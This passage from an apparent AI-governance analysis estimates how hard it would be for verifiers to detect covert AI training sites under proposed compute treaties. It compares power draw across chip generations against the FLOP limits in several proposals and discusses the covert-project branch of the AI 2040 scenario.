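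Connections between sites can also help the verifier. The sites may share suppliers, managers and technicians, and they must exchange data to train one model. One informant or set of purchase records could expose several sites, and once inspectors found one, they would know what to look for at the rest. A verifier who finds one site is therefore more likely to find the whole fleet. These connections don't necessarily make the first discovery more likely, although each extra site needs more staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

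Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records and satellite images as independent sources, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. If each had a 10% chance of revealing a site, the two together would have a 19% chance. But a state that disguised a building would probably also pay attention to its electricity records, so combining the two sources is likely to help less than this suggests.

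### Time to reach treaty limits

How much a larger footprint helps a verifier also depends on where an agreement sets its limit on computation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four existing proposals limit the total computation in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, as do Miotti and colleagues.

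A 10 MW site with A100s would have about 2,700 H100e. At 35% utilization, slightly above the average for BLOOM's A100s, it would perform about 9.3 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^25 in about four months, but would need 34 years to reach 10^27. A state willing to wait could use a much smaller site for the lower limits. The next table gives the site power needed to reach each limit in one year at the same utilization.

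| Limit (FLOP) | V100 | A100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.5 MW | 0.3 MW | 0.08 MW |
| 10^25 | 4.6 MW | 3.4 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 10^27 | 460 MW | 342 MW | 79 MW |

At the 10^24 limit, the use of old chips would hardly help a verifier find the site. An A100 site would draw 0.3 MW, four times the 0.08 MW of an NVL72 site, but more than ten thousand data centers draw roughly that much or more, as do many hospitals and supermarkets. At 10^25, the A100 site would still draw well below 10 MW. At 10^27, it would draw more power than nearly all data centers and need about 290,000 A100s, and the state would have trouble obtaining both the chips and the electricity. An NVL72 site would also be large at 10^27, but its 79 MW would be only slightly more than an average American cryptocurrency mine draws.

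Two of the proposals also limit a site's speed. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^19 FLOP/s in one place, and Aguirre more than 10^20. The lower limit is almost exactly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. A site just above it would draw about 38 MW with A100s and 9 MW with NVL72 racks. Running a smaller site for longer doesn't raise its speed, so a site that exceeds a speed limit would always be several times larger with old chips than with new ones.

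A state that keeps its site small by taking longer gives the verifier more time to find it. At 10 MW, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 125 days with A100s and 29 days with NVL72 racks. If a verifier had a 10% chance of finding each site in a year of operation, it would have a 3.5% chance of finding the A100 site before the run ended and a 0.8% chance of finding the NVL72 site. Preparing either site would add months, bringing the two chances closer together.

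How quickly an agreement must register existing chips also depends on how fast those chips can compute. Scher and colleagues want clusters of 1,000 H100e registered by the tenth day, shortly before they calculate such a cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. A cluster of A100s with the same H100e rating, using 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization, would take 33 days. The schedule therefore leaves more time to register old chips than it seems to, and inspectors with limited time could reasonably register newer chips first.

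### The covert project in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes much larger secret projects. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build AI smarter than humans, and they delay its creation until 2040. One of the main risks is that a state hides some of its chips and continues development in secret.

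In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. He writes that most are in giant data centers that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, which makes them hard to hide, and that customer records would lead to most of the others. The remaining 1.5% might be in a covert project, which would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

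Other estimates connected with the scenario are lower. One is that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) if it started a year before the agreement. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e out of some 200 million worldwide. That is 0.25% of the total, but 50 times the fleet in the worked estimate. The next table applies the same power calculation to this larger fleet.

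| Equipment | Chips needed | Site power | Number of 10 MW sites | Chance of finding at least one, at 1% per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4.0 million | 2,510 MW | 251 | 92% |
| A100 | 1.6 million | 1,870 MW | 187 | 85% |
| H100 | 500,000 | 920 MW | 93 | 61% |
| GB200 NVL72 | 198,000 | 430 MW | 43 | 35% |

(The last column assumes independent discoveries, so the true chances could be much lower.)

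With A100s, the project would have more IT power than any American data center covered by Epoch AI's estimates in the earlier comparison, including Colossus 2. If the state divided it into 10 MW sites, it would have to hide nearly 200 of them. If the verifier had even a 1% chance of finding each site, it would have a good chance of finding at least one. At 10% per site, it would almost certainly find one whichever chips the state used, so using old chips would make no practical difference.

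A state could use A100s or V100s for part of a project this size, but most of the compute would have to come from newer chips. Using only A100s would take 1.6 million of them, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect only about a million advanced AI chips of all kinds to remain untraced. If all of those were A100s, they would provide about 315,000 H100e.

H100s are a more realistic choice. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million of them into China, and this project would need 500,000. By 2029 the H100 will be seven years old, as the V100 was when the GB200 appeared. An H100 project would draw about 920 MW, roughly twice as much as one with NVL72 racks. The larger footprint could make the site somewhat easier for a verifier to find, but it would help much less than the ratios for A100s and V100s suggest.

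The chance of detecting such a project remains a matter of judgment. In *Plan A*, a post about further work on the scenario, Larsen (2026) writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still quite uncertain. He says that better ways to prevent, deter and detect such projects, among other subjects, need more research.
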